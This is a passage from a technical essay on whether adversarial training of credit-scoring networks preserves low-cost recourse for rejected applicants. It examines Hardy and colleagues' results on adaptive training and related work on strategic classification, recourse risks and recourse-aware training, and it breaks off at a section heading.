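The sphere measure gives no score to a counterfactual with no real examples in its sphere. If the average omits such cases, a model's result could improve because some of its counterfactuals are far from the data. The five-neighbour measure doesn't have this problem, and it gives a result in the same direction.

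The units in the charts for the sphere measure are also unclear. By default, CARLA rescales each feature by its minimum and maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1. With HELOC's 21 features, two people can then be at most √21, or about 4.6, apart. The sphere's radius could be at most 0.92, and the average distance inside a sphere can't exceed its radius, but the chart's scale runs to 2.0. On Give Me Some Credit, the limit would be 0.66, but the scale runs to 0.9.

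Unless these scales extend far beyond the data, Hardy and colleagues either scaled the features or calculated the measure differently from how they describe. If they divided each feature by its standard deviation instead, every radius in the study would correspond to a different change in the original features. For weekly working hours that run from 1 to 99 with a standard deviation of 12, a change of 0.05 is almost five hours under the library's default scaling, but 36 minutes when hours are divided by their standard deviation.

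### Whether the title holds for IAAT

The 2023 paper's title is a claim about adaptive training in general, but its results support the claim only for MMA. Even for MMA, the text under the cost charts reads "almost no increase over natural training."

Hardy and colleagues compare IAAT's costs only with those of fixed-radius training. What they wrote about IAAT's costs would be true even if IAAT had raised the average cost of recourse by 50% over natural training, as it would have if the averages were, hypothetically, 0.20 under natural training, 0.30 under IAAT and 0.40 under fixed-radius training. They point out several times that MMA matched natural training, so they would probably have mentioned it if IAAT had done the same.

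Their theoretical argument doesn't close this gap. They reason that low-cost recourse remains available if a person's radius under adaptive training is smaller than her recourse cost under natural training. Our applicant's cost is 0.143 in ℓ∞, so a radius of 0.10 would meet this condition. But the radius only guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary. Training on other applicants could still move the boundary to a distance of 0.18, which would raise her recourse cost above 0.143.

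MMA and IAAT also differed in accuracy. On Adult and HELOC, IAAT lost as much performance as training with a moderate fixed radius did. Hardy and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive training adds robustness with little harm to recourse and standard performance therefore fits MMA but not IAAT. The thesis title, which refers only to improved trade-offs, better describes the evidence on both methods.

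### How far the results reach

The study trained one network for each combination of method and dataset, and it gives no error bars or significance tests, although it calls some differences significant. With 1,000 people, a low-cost recourse rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, but that covers only the uncertainty from which people were sampled. Training again with a different random seed could also move the boundary, and the study doesn't show by how much. Chance is a less likely explanation for results that hold on all three datasets, but the uncertainty matters most for claims about small differences, such as "close to natural training".

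All 21 networks also had the same small architecture. Mądry and colleagues' image networks needed extra capacity to be robust. If the same is true here, a larger network might bend its decision boundary around individual applicants and be robust at the same fixed radius with less damage to accuracy or recourse. The gap between fixed-radius and adaptive training could therefore shrink as networks get larger. Krishna and colleagues tried deeper and wider networks, but only with fixed-radius training.

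Without the categorical features, recourse for the Adult models can't include changes such as a new occupation. Age is numeric, so it presumably remained, and both the attacks and the recourse searches could change it unless it was held fixed. CARLA lists the immutable features for each dataset, but Hardy and colleagues don't discuss whether the attacks or the searches kept those features fixed.

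The study ran MMA with the default settings of its original software and doesn't state the value of d_max, the margin beyond which MMA stops pushing the boundary away. Ding and colleagues' ℓ∞ experiments on images included values from 12/255 (about 0.047) to 0.45. At 0.047, MMA would stop just before the cost of a person's recourse reached the 0.05 threshold for low cost, while at 0.45 it would keep pushing well beyond every attack radius in the study. How to interpret a finding that MMA preserves low-cost recourse therefore depends on which value was used.

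The study used only PGD attacks, so it can't show whether MMA's drop under AutoAttack on CIFAR10 would also occur on credit data. The estimated distances to the boundary depend on PGD as well, so they may be too large.

### Later work

By October 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the study or extended it to measure recourse under IAAT or MMA. Yetukuri's doctoral dissertation, *Towards socially acceptable algorithmic models* (2024), lists the paper among the publications that contributed to it, but its chapters deal with users' preferences, fairness between groups, recommendations that don't depend on a particular model, and search queries in online shopping.

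*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later experiment. Its method searches for counterfactuals during training. It treats an unfinished counterfactual, in which no feature has yet changed by ε, as an adversarial example. It then trains the model to tell the finished counterfactual apart from a real member of the target class, until the counterfactuals start to resemble real data.

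If a feature such as age can't change, the method gives the real example the same age as the counterfactual before comparing them. This should teach the model to rely less on age, so that people can get a different decision by changing other things.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared their method with conventional training on nine datasets, including Adult and Give Me Some Credit, and report that robustness improved on all nine. The table shows the results on the four real tabular datasets when age had to stay fixed. Cost is the ℓ1 distance to a valid counterfactual, with one standard error in brackets.

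| Dataset | Change in recourse cost | Sensitivity to age, conventional training | Sensitivity to age, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −4.0% (4.0) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| California housing | −44.2% (1.4) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Credit card default | +18.2% (4.4) | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66.0% (1.4) | 0.16 | 0.71 |

On Give Me Some Credit, the model became more robust and the cost of recourse fell by about two-thirds, which goes further than the 2023 claim that costs stay the same. But the model also became more sensitive to age, so the intended mechanism can't explain the reduction. On the credit card data, sensitivity to age fell to zero, yet the cost of recourse still rose. Altmeyer and colleagues think the cost rose because more realistic counterfactuals lie further away.

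The adversarial examples in these experiments use the same limit ε for everyone, so the lower recourse costs on two of the datasets did not require individual radii. The experiments compared the method only with conventional training, so they do not show whether IAAT or MMA would have done better.

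## When a model can be more robust without making recourse dearer

Hardy and colleagues found that MMA lowered the attack success rate on their income and credit data but left the distances to the decision boundary and the costs of recourse close to those under natural training. They call this result "unintuitive" and leave the explanation to further research.

The result is odd because an attack on a rejected applicant's input and her own search for recourse both aim to find an approved input close to hers. If attacks fail more often, some rejected applicants should need larger changes to get approved. Both findings could still be true for several reasons, some of which would be much better for a lender than others.

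### Attack success and cheap recourse among rejected people

The following argument isn't in the paper, but it needs only the definitions. Consider the people whom a model rejects. Suppose that the attack and the recourse search use the same norm and can change the same features, that the attack tries to overturn the model's decision, and that both always find the nearest approved input. An attack with radius ε then succeeds against a person exactly when there is an approved input within ε of her. Her recourse costs ε or less under exactly the same condition. Therefore, among rejected people,

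attack success rate at ε = share whose recourse costs at most ε

If a third of the people a model rejects have recourse that costs at most 0.05, an attack with a radius of 0.05 succeeds against that same third. The floor on the cost of recourse under fixed-radius training is the special case in which both shares are zero. Under these conditions, no training method can lower one share without lowering the other.

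The average cost follows from the same curve. If A(ε) is the shared rate, then

average cost = ∫₀^∞ (1 − A(ε)) dε

Suppose a new model rejects the same people as the old one, and attacks on them succeed ten percentage points less often at every radius up to 0.25 and no more often at larger radii. Their average cost of recourse must then rise by at least 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025.

MMA's result is therefore possible only if one of the conditions fails, the two measurements cover different people, or the increase in cost is too small to see.

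### Robustness that only approved people gain

Hardy and colleagues measured attack success on the whole test set but recourse only on a sample of rejected people. If a model rejects a share ρ of everyone, then

overall attack success = ρ × (rate among the rejected) + (1 − ρ) × (rate among the approved)

The overall rate can fall because approvals have become harder to overturn, which has nothing to do with recourse.

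Suppose a lender looks only at income and lowers its threshold for approval from 0.50 to 0.48. None of these six applicants gets a different decision, but their distances to the threshold change:

| Income | Decision | Distance, threshold at 0.50 | Distance, threshold at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | rejected | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.42 | rejected | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.46 | rejected | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.54 | approved | 0.04 | 0.06 |
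| 0.60 | approved | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | approved | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The new model is more robust to an attack with a radius of 0.05, which now succeeds against one of the six applicants, down from two. The average cost of recourse also falls, from 0.107 to 0.087, and the share of rejected people with a recourse cost below 0.05 is still one in three.

The lender has gained very little, though. The applicant at 0.54 has no reason to get herself rejected. The likely attacker is a rejected applicant who overstates her income, and doing so is no harder than before. The rejected applicant at 0.46 now needs to add only 0.02 instead of 0.04. At a radius of 0.07, two of the three rejected applicants can attack successfully, up from one.

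Security researchers who work with tabular data often specify which decision the attacker wants to escape. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) call this the source class in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. In fraud detection, for example, the attacker wants the model to classify a fraudulent transaction as legitimate, so the source class is fraud.

Kireev and colleagues also let the training radius depend on the attacker's potential gain. The radius for each example is that gain minus a minimum profit, so a $2,000 fraud gets a larger radius than a $200 one. They found that defences that treat every example as equally important can make a model less robust against attackers who care about profit. If a lender used the size of the loan as the gain, this method would raise the cost of recourse most for the people who asked to borrow the most.

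Two things suggest that approved people account for at least part of MMA's gain. MMA's objective adds up shortfalls in margin, so it can favour a boundary closer to the smaller class, as it did for the lender with one defaulter and three repayers. Also, 93% of people in Give Me Some Credit are in the favourable class. If a model rejects about 7%, making every rejection impossible to overturn would lower the overall attack success rate by at most about seven points. Any larger drop would have to come partly from approved people.

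The classes in HELOC are nearly equal in size, so the shift towards the smaller class should be much weaker there. But MMA's recourse costs were close to those of natural training on HELOC too, so this shift can't be the whole explanation.

The measured distances to the boundary would also make more sense if the robustness gain went to approved people. If those distances were measured on the same 1,000 rejected people as in the recourse tests, their match with the natural model's distances shows only that little changed for rejected people, and the improvement across the whole test set came from approved people.

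### Different norms for attacks and costs

PGD's sign steps move every feature by the same amount, which suits an ℓ∞ limit, but Hardy and colleagues measured the average cost of recourse in ℓ2. These two distances can change independently.

Suppose an applicant's score is 1 short of approval under two linear models, one with weights of 3 and 4 and the other with weights of 7 and 0. Her ℓ∞ distance from approval is 1/7, or about 0.143, under both models, so they are equally robust to an ℓ∞ attack in her case. Her recourse cost, measured as ℓ2 distance, is 0.20 under the first model and 0.143 under the second, which uses a single feature. That is a 29% reduction with no loss of ℓ∞ robustness for her.

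If the weights are 5 and 0 instead, both distances are 0.20. Her ℓ∞ distance is 40% larger than under the model that uses both features, and her ℓ2 cost is the same. An ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 0.15 would succeed against the model that uses both features but fails against this one.

Adversarial training in ℓ∞ encourages this kind of change. The worst attack on a linear model shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training favors a small sum. The sum is 7 for weights of 3 and 4 but 5 for weights of 5 and 0, although both pairs have an ℓ2 length of 5. With HELOC's 21 features, the ℓ2 cost under a linear model can be anywhere from 1 to 4.6 times the ℓ∞ distance, so this kind of change can be large.

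When the model relies on one feature, the applicant loses the option of getting approval by saving more, but the average ℓ2 cost doesn't reflect that loss.

The problem also affects the low-cost recourse rate, even though that rate uses ℓ∞, because Growing Spheres and SCFE look for short ℓ2 routes. Hardy and colleagues recorded the largest change to any one feature along whichever route the search returned. With weights of 3 and 4, an ℓ∞ attack of 0.15 succeeds because raising both features by 0.143 is enough. The shortest ℓ2 route raises savings by 0.16, so a low-cost threshold of 0.15 would exclude it. With weights of 6.25 and 0, the attack and the recourse search both need a change of 0.16, so the attack would fail. The measured low-cost rate would be zero under both models.

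### What an average can hide

If retraining changes the recourse costs of the three rejected applicants in the earlier example from 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04 to 0.17, 0.08 and 0.07, the average is still 0.107. An attack with a radius of 0.05 succeeded against one of the three before retraining and now fails against all of them. However, the recourse cost for the applicant closest to approval rises by 75%.

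If the average stays the same, an improvement at small radii must come with a loss at larger ones. At a radius of 0.18, for example, attacks now succeed against all three applicants instead of two. Hardy and colleagues found no such loss, since MMA improved robustness at all five of their attack radii. But the largest radius was 0.25, so their test wouldn't have shown a loss beyond that.

The average cost may also be too insensitive to show changes near the boundary. The chart of Growing Spheres costs on HELOC has marked values up to 5. Attack success among rejected people could fall by ten percentage points at every radius up to 0.25 while the average ℓ∞ cost rose by only 0.025. Even if the ℓ2 increase were several times larger, it would be hard to see on the chart. MMA could therefore have raised costs noticeably for people close to approval and still have shown "almost no increase" on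 average.

The low-cost recourse rate is more sensitive, and under MMA it also stayed close to the natural model's, but it uses only one threshold, 0.05. If a person's recourse cost rises from 0.06 to 0.12, an attack of size 0.10 that would have succeeded before now fails, but the low-cost rate doesn't change because both costs are above 0.05.

### Attacks that miss nearby approvals

A model can also appear robust because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that exist. The best-known cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients give an attack such as PGD no useful direction even though an adversarial example is close by.

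Suppose the lender multiplies both weights and the constant in its original score by 1,000. Our applicant's score falls from −1 to −1,000. With the standard logistic function, her probability of approval is about e^−1000, which an ordinary computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so PGD does not move her, even though the boundary is still only 0.143 away.

Something similar happens in real networks. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein examine a CIFAR10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% under a gradient attack on the usual cross-entropy loss, and 40.2% under the full AutoAttack ensemble. Dividing the network's class scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD much more effective.

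The evidence on methods that treat training examples differently is mixed. One such method, GAIRAT, gives more weight to examples that PGD can make the model misclassify in fewer steps. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the model's class scores by ten while constructing the attack. GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 53.8% to 43.9%, below the 46.7% that fixed-radius training achieved under ordinary PGD, which was the stronger of the two attacks on that model. Running PGD for 200 steps had barely affected GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack would not have revealed the problem.

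*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports a later test of GAIRAT, which did much worse under three attacks that don't follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The paper's own method also emphasises the less robust examples, but its results were stable across all the attacks.

Fakorede and colleagues compared several methods on the same type of network. Moving from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for fixed-radius training and 5.0 points for their first confidence formula, which gives each example its own radius. The drop was 12.6 points for MMA, 13.4 for the reweighting method MAIL and 18.5 for GAIRAT. A method can therefore adapt to individual examples without making PGD much less reliable, but PGD was clearly too optimistic for some such methods, including MMA.

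MMA's weakness is also hard to detect. Ding and colleagues ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images and found no case where it succeeded after PGD had failed. Croce and Hein's gradient-free attack was also weaker than the gradient attack on cross-entropy, leaving MMA with 55.5% accuracy rather than 50.1%. Only the attacks aimed at particular wrong classes exposed the problem. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) likewise argues that attacks can overestimate robustness for subtler reasons than the usual forms of gradient masking.

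Some of these problems should be smaller in a lender's model, which has only two classes. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the score times a number whose sign depends only on the correct label. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the score by ten leaves each step unchanged unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero. GAIRAT's sensitivity to scaling might therefore disappear, though PGD can still go wrong where the decision boundary curves.

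Attacks on MMA failed more often, yet Growing Spheres, which doesn't use gradients, still found low-cost recourse. Masking could explain both results, but two of Hardy and colleagues' other findings are evidence against it. SCFE does follow gradients, and its costs under MMA were also close to those under natural training. More importantly, the distances to the boundary were measured with PGD itself. If PGD had missed many nearby approvals under MMA, the measured distances should have been longer than the natural model's, but they weren't.

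### Changes in who is rejected, and wrong rejections

Retraining usually changes some decisions, which changes who is included in the average cost of recourse for rejected people. Newly rejected people with low-cost recourse can pull the average down even while costs rise for everyone else. Conversely, a model that approves more people can raise the average by removing the lowest-cost cases. One remedy is to average over the same group of people for every model, assigning a cost of zero to anyone the model approves.

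Some rejected applicants would have repaid. Fixed-radius training, IAAT and MMA all train the model to predict the correct label, so none of them trains it to keep a wrong rejection when the input is perturbed. Recourse can therefore become easier for these applicants while the model becomes more robust for others.

Wrongly rejecting people who would have repaid can also distort the test if the attack uses true labels, because it then pushes those people away from approval. Suppose a model rejects 100 people, 40 of whom would have repaid, and all 100 could get approval with a change of less than 0.15. The share with recourse below 0.15 is 100%, but the attack success rate is only 60%. If a second model rejects 100 people at the same distances and 50 of them would have repaid, its attack success rate is 50%. The second model appears more robust only because more of its rejections are wrong.

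Kireev and colleagues, whose datasets include about 300,000 home loan applicants, calculate attack success only for examples the model classifies correctly. This separates security from accuracy, but it leaves out applicants the model wrongly rejects, who have the strongest claim to a different decision.

Wrong rejections probably explain little of MMA's result on Adult and HELOC, where its accuracy hardly changed. They could matter more for IAAT, which lost accuracy on both datasets.

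### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that a researcher could check:

| Possible explanation | What the measurements should show |
|---|---|
| Approved people gained the robustness | Attack success falls among approved people but not among rejected people |
| The norms differ | The cost of recourse rises when the search minimises ℓ∞ distance |
| The average hides the change | Costs rise near the boundary when one plots the whole distribution |
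| PGD misses nearby approvals | Another search finds approved inputs closer to the same people |
| Different people are rejected | The gain disappears among people whom both models reject |
| Wrong rejections count as robust | The gain disappears when the attack targets the model's own decision |

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) runs five standard checks on the quality of the attack. One-step attacks shouldn't beat iterative ones, and attacks made without access to the model shouldn't beat those made with it. Success should increase with the radius and reach 100% when the radius is unlimited. Finally, random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples where PGD found none, which the paper tested by drawing 100,000 random points around each image that had withstood PGD.

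Random sampling should be more informative for a table with 20 features than for a CIFAR10 image with 3,072 pixel values. Hardy and colleagues already have something close to this check, because Growing Spheres is a random search. If it found a counterfactual within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 from a rejected person, and PGD found none at that radius, PGD missed it. Another option is Kireev and colleagues' greedy search, which changes one feature at a time and needs only the model's score. It can also handle categorical features, which Hardy and colleagues removed from the Adult dataset.

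No published study seems to have made the comparisons that would settle the question. Hardy and colleagues don't report attack success separately for rejected and approved people. Krishna and colleagues report the average ℓ2 cost and validity of recommendations, but they average over the test set rather than over a fixed group of people whom every model rejects. Kireev and colleagues specify the attacker's starting class but don't study recourse.

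The missing tests would take little compute on networks as small as those in the 2023 study. The most useful one would run a reliable ℓ∞ attack on the people whom both the natural model and the MMA model reject, and measure how often it overturns each model's decision. If the attack succeeds less often against the MMA model at some radius, then fewer of these people have ℓ∞ recourse within that distance under MMA, even if their average ℓ2 cost is the same under both models.

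## Keeping the recourse that reflects real improvement

An attack and a recourse recommendation can lead a rejected applicant to the same approved input, so measuring attack success can't show which changes a lender should block. The lender loses money when a change gets an applicant approved without making her more likely to repay. If the change really improves her finances, the lender has good reason to allow it.

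Hardy and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that recourse should represent "true movements towards a desired class". They say nobody should offer an applicant a change that merely fools the model, because she may end up with a loan she can't repay. On this view, a change counts as an attack only if it leaves the true outcome unchanged. IAAT uses the same idea when it shrinks a radius after a successful attack, since the true class may change there, but it has no data on the true outcomes of changed inputs.

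### Two applicants at the same distance

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's total debt to the largest amount owed on any one account, and approves the applicant if the sum is €15,000 or less. Ana and Ben each owe €10,000, including €6,000 on one account. Each sum is €16,000, so the lender rejects both.

Ana pays €1,000 off one of her smaller accounts. Ben opens a new account and moves €1,000 of his largest balance into it. Both sums fall to €15,000, and the lender approves both applicants. If each feature is scaled so that €0 is 0 and €20,000 is 1, Ana and Ben have each changed one feature by 0.05, so the two changes are the same length in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

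Now suppose that the amount people owe affects whether they repay, but the number of accounts does not. Then only Ana has become a better risk. If both had defaulted in the training data, their records and labels would be identical, and IAAT would have no basis for giving them different radii. Different radii would not solve the problem either. The ℓ∞ region has the same width in every feature, so any radius large enough to cover Ben's change also covers Ana's.

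IAAT and MMA both keep the original label for the changed record, without any test of whether the changed applicant would repay a loan.

The training data contain some indirect evidence. If many people with a total debt of €10,000 and a largest balance of €5,000 repaid, their records will move the boundary closer to Ben. But they may have repaid because careful borrowers tend to spread their debts, in which case Ben gains nothing by copying them.

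The lender could distinguish Ana's payment from Ben's transfer by approving anyone with a total debt of €9,000 or less. Ana's payment would still be enough for approval, but Ben's transfer would not help him get approved. This rule changes which features the model uses, and choosing a different radius does not do that directly.

### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification studies what happens when people change their features in response to a classifier, and much of this research treats every such change as gaming. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) states the underlying causal assumption that no feature affects the outcome, even indirectly. Models of improvement instead assume that people can change only their underlying effort, which then changes their features, so gaming is impossible. A credit file can contain both gaming and improvement,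 as the examples of Ana and Ben show.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement for a person with features x as

I(f; x) = E[outcome after she responds to classifier f, given x] − E[outcome, given x]

If 40% of people with Ana and Ben's original record repay, and owing €1,000 less would raise this to 46%, the improvement is 0.06 for Ana and zero for Ben. Miller and colleagues say that a classifier incentivises improvement if the average improvement over everyone is positive, and gaming otherwise. By this definition, a rule still incentivises improvement if one person responds as Ana did and nine respond as Ben did.

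A classifier that uses only a feature with no effect on the outcome can still lead people to improve, if changing that feature together with one that does affect the outcome is easier than changing it alone. For example, a rule based only on the largest balance could encourage people to pay off debt if banks made it hard to open new accounts. The lender therefore can't decide which features to remove just by checking whether they affect the outcome. It also has to know how hard each change is for people.

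Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that incentivise improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure of the data. A method that always solved the design problem could also be used to work out which features cause which. Adaptive radii are therefore unlikely to distinguish real improvement by themselves, because they are derived from the same past records as natural training.

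*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who doesn't know which features matter and learns this from people's strategic changes. Our lender could approve some people like Ana and Ben and see who repays, though it would have to wait for the loans to end and bear the losses from any defaults.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) doesn't need a list of causal features, because it assumes that people who change their features become as likely to have a good outcome as people who already had those features. But if people with smaller balances repay more often for some reason other than the balance itself, this assumption credits Ben with an improvement he hasn't made.

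*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) gives the lender a reason to look for causal features anyway. If people are willing to change enough, a classifier based on causal features moves them out of the ambiguous region near the boundary and makes fewer errors. Short-sighted applicants may feel worse off when gaming stops working, but they can gain in the long run. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) also lets people's changes affect the true outcome, and focuses on keeping the classifier accurate when they do.

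Gaming isn't always bad, either. Miller and colleagues note that the word usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system, and cite work arguing that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over decisions about them. Suppose Ben would have repaid the loan anyway. His transfer doesn't make him more likely to repay, so it counts as gaming, but it also corrects the lender's mistake in rejecting him. A lender that blocks every route to approval except real improvement may leave wrongly rejected people with no easy remedy.

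### When recourse makes decisions less accurate

Even real improvement can lead to more mistakes, according to *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023). The paper compares two extreme cases. In the compliant case, people who change their features acquire the repayment chances that go with the new features. In the defiant case, their chances stay the same. In one of the paper's examples of defiance, a patient takes cough drops before a symptom-based Covid test, which may change the result but not the infection.

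Their Theorem 1 concerns the classifier that makes the fewest possible mistakes before anyone receives recourse. They assume that people on its decision boundary have a 50% chance of the good outcome, and that recourse moves rejected people exactly to the boundary. Recourse then increases the classifier's mistakes in both cases.

Take 100 rejected people, each with a 20% chance of repaying. Rejecting them all produces 20 mistakes on average. If all of them use recourse, the lender approves them all, and the results are:

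| | Would repay | Would default | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recourse, all rejected | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Defiant, all approved | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Compliant, all approved | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Fokkema and colleagues use the compliant result to answer people who hope to fix recourse by recommending only real improvements. They conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial in its current form. In their experiments on simulated and real data, mistakes increased in a large majority of cases.

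I find the defiant result more worrying than the compliant one. Suppose the lender gains one unit from a repaid loan, loses one from a default, and gets nothing from a rejection. In the defiant case, it loses 60 units. In the compliant case, its profit stays at zero because 50 repaid loans offset 50 defaults. Its mistakes still rise from 20 to 50, because the repaid loans don't cancel mistakes. The 20 were good borrowers it turned away, and the 50 are borrowers who default. Compliance therefore still does harm, since it leaves 50 people with loans they can't repay.

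The theorem also gives a reason to preserve the lowest-cost recourse. For a rejected person whose chance of repaying is p, recourse adds an average of 1 − 2p mistakes in the defiant case and ½ − p in the compliant case. At p = 0.20 these are 0.60 and 0.30, but at p = 0.45 they are 0.10 and 0.05. If people closer to the boundary are more likely to repay, low-cost recourse adds the fewest mistakes per person, even when all of it is gaming.

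A lender that expects gaming may raise its threshold in advance. Suppose it approves incomes of 0.50 or more, and every rejected applicant within 0.10 of the threshold overstates her income. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.60, it approves the same people as it would have without gaming, but everyone with a true income between 0.50 and 0.60 now has to overstate it to be approved. Fokkema and colleagues find that this strategy cancels the harm to accuracy in the defiant case and leaves only the extra burden on applicants. In the compliant case, a lender that plans for recourse can make fewer mistakes than it would without recourse, because people have to improve more to get approved.

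Most recourse methods don't account for the chance of a good outcome at the point they recommend. Some choose points further inside the favourable class to get realistic records, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that these methods don't check the chance of repayment there, so they would avoid the harm only by luck.

### Whether robust models give more plausible counterfactuals

Robust training might still help if it makes the model rely on more meaningful features. Earlier work on images found that counterfactuals from robust models looked more like their target class. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) measured this on MNIST and on tabular California housing data.

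For each dataset, he trained one network normally and three more with PGD at fixed radii of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. He then searched for counterfactuals with two stopping rules. One search stopped just past the boundary, as soon as the model gave the target class a probability above 50%. The other continued until the gradient was close to zero or 1,000 steps had passed, to find an example typical of the class according to the model.

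The table gives the average distance from each counterfactual to its 100 nearest real neighbours in the target class, so lower values mean more plausible counterfactuals. The two datasets use different distance measures, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and stopping point | Natural | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, at the boundary | 0.437 | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.412 |
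| MNIST, beyond it | 0.390 | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.221 |
| California housing, at the boundary | 1.673 | 1.390 | 1.224 | 1.196 |
| California housing, beyond it | 2.358 | 2.632 | 2.884 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, robust training improved both the boundary counterfactuals and the deeper ones. On the housing data, it improved the boundary counterfactuals but made the deeper ones less plausible. Senthilkumar suggests that training had moved the model's representation of a typical case away from the real data. The most robust housing model also lost more than eight percentage points of clean accuracy.

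The results at the decision boundary matter most for low-cost recourse, because the lowest-cost change ends at the boundary. But Fokkema and colleagues' argument gives a lender reason to recommend changes that take people further into the favourable class, where robust training made the housing counterfactuals less plausible.

The boundary results also appear to conflict with Hardy and colleagues' theory. Hardy and colleagues expected fixed-radius training to push counterfactuals away from the favourable class, and in their experiments adaptive training produced closer counterfactuals than fixed-radius training. Senthilkumar compared fixed-radius training with natural training, so both sets of measurements can be right. Housing data and credit records may also behave differently, and his thesis used only one network architecture for each dataset.

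None of this would distinguish Ana from Ben. A person who owes €10,000 with a largest balance of €5,000 looks like an ordinary borrower, so Ben's new record can be plausible even though his chance of repaying hasn't changed.

### Training a model so that recourse exists

Instead of hoping that robust training leaves good recourse in place, a lender can make recourse part of the training objective. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, do this by reversing adversarial training:

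min over θ of the average of L(θ, x, y) + λ · min over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, approve)

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, Δ is the set of changes that the lender considers reasonable. A search over Δ finds the change that brings each person closest to approval, and the model is trained to approve her after that change, whatever her original label. Adversarial training instead looks for the change that does most harm to the correct decision.

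Suppose Δ allows our applicant, whose score is −1, to increase income and savings by up to 0.10 each. The best change takes her score to −0.30. With the standard logistic loss and λ at 0.8, the value Ross and colleagues chose, she adds 1.00 to the objective if she would default. If training increases both weights by half and adjusts the constant to keep her current score at −1, the same change takes her to +0.05 and she adds only 0.85. Because the model is now more sensitive to income and savings, her ℓ∞ distance from approval falls from 0.143 to 0.095, even though her current score is unchanged.

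Ross and colleagues tested this on Adult, COMPAS, bail records and German Credit. They allowed changes of up to 0.75 standard deviations in one or two features per dataset. The table gives percentages for natural training (λ = 0) and for their method, with recourse found by gradient search.

| Dataset | Rejected people with recourse, natural | Rejected people with recourse, Ross and colleagues | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, Ross and colleagues |
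|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 21.0 | 49.6 | 83.0 | 78.7 |
| COMPAS | 57.9 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 56.5 |
| Bail | 31.7 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 62.9 |
| German Credit | 80.4 | 86.4 | 60.0 | 52.7 |

They describe this as improving recourse without sacrificing performance, which is hard to accept for COMPAS, where accuracy fell by ten points. The precision, recall and accuracy they report for COMPAS imply that the model gave about 98% of people the favourable decision, up from about 72%, so the 100% recourse rate covers only about ten rejected people in a test set of 500. Adult is better evidence, because the share of favourable decisions hardly changed while the share of rejected people with recourse more than doubled.

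The result also depends on the search method. With a fast one-step search, recourse on Adult rose from 0.7% to 49.8%, but with a search using a linear approximation of the model, it fell from 22.0% to 5.3%, probably because the approximation was poor.

The method can also guarantee recourse by lowering the score needed for approval. Ross and colleagues use held-out data to choose a threshold at which, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of people either are approved immediately or have recourse. On Adult, this reduced the F1 score from 0.636 to 0.526. A lender could meet the same guarantee by approving everyone, so meeting it is little evidence that the recourse is good.

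To test whether the method made models fragile, Ross and colleagues added random noise to the features that people could change, with a typical size of 0.1 standard deviations or slightly more. On Adult, 92.6% of decisions stayed the same, compared with 97.6% under natural training. On German Credit the figures were 92.0% and 97.0%, while on COMPAS and the bail data the decisions became slightly more stable. The recommendations were also fairly robust. On Adult, 86.5% of those from the gradient search still worked after the noise, down from 100%.

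Random noise is a weak test because it rarely moves someone in the worst direction. In tests with other kinds of perturbation, including DeepFool attacks, robustness was within 0.03 of that under natural training. But whenever more rejected people have recourse within Δ, an attack that can make the same changes can succeed against more of them.

Ross and colleagues recognise that someone may raise her income, get the loan and still fail to repay. They couldn't observe the outcomes of changed records, so they looked for indirect signs of real improvement. On German Credit, a search that followed an assumed causal model found recourse for more people as λ increased. Classifiers also distinguished recommended records from real ones with only 47% to 56% accuracy. Both results make the recommendations more credible, although Ben could also pass the classifier check.

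The choice of Δ can also undermine the aim. On COMPAS, the only feature that could change was the number of prior crimes, and one recommendation was to have 1.333 fewer, though a person can't remove past crimes. The justification was that some features of a person's history can improve if she waits and applies again, but then the recommendation is a claim about future records, which the model was not trained on.

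### Relying on features that people can change

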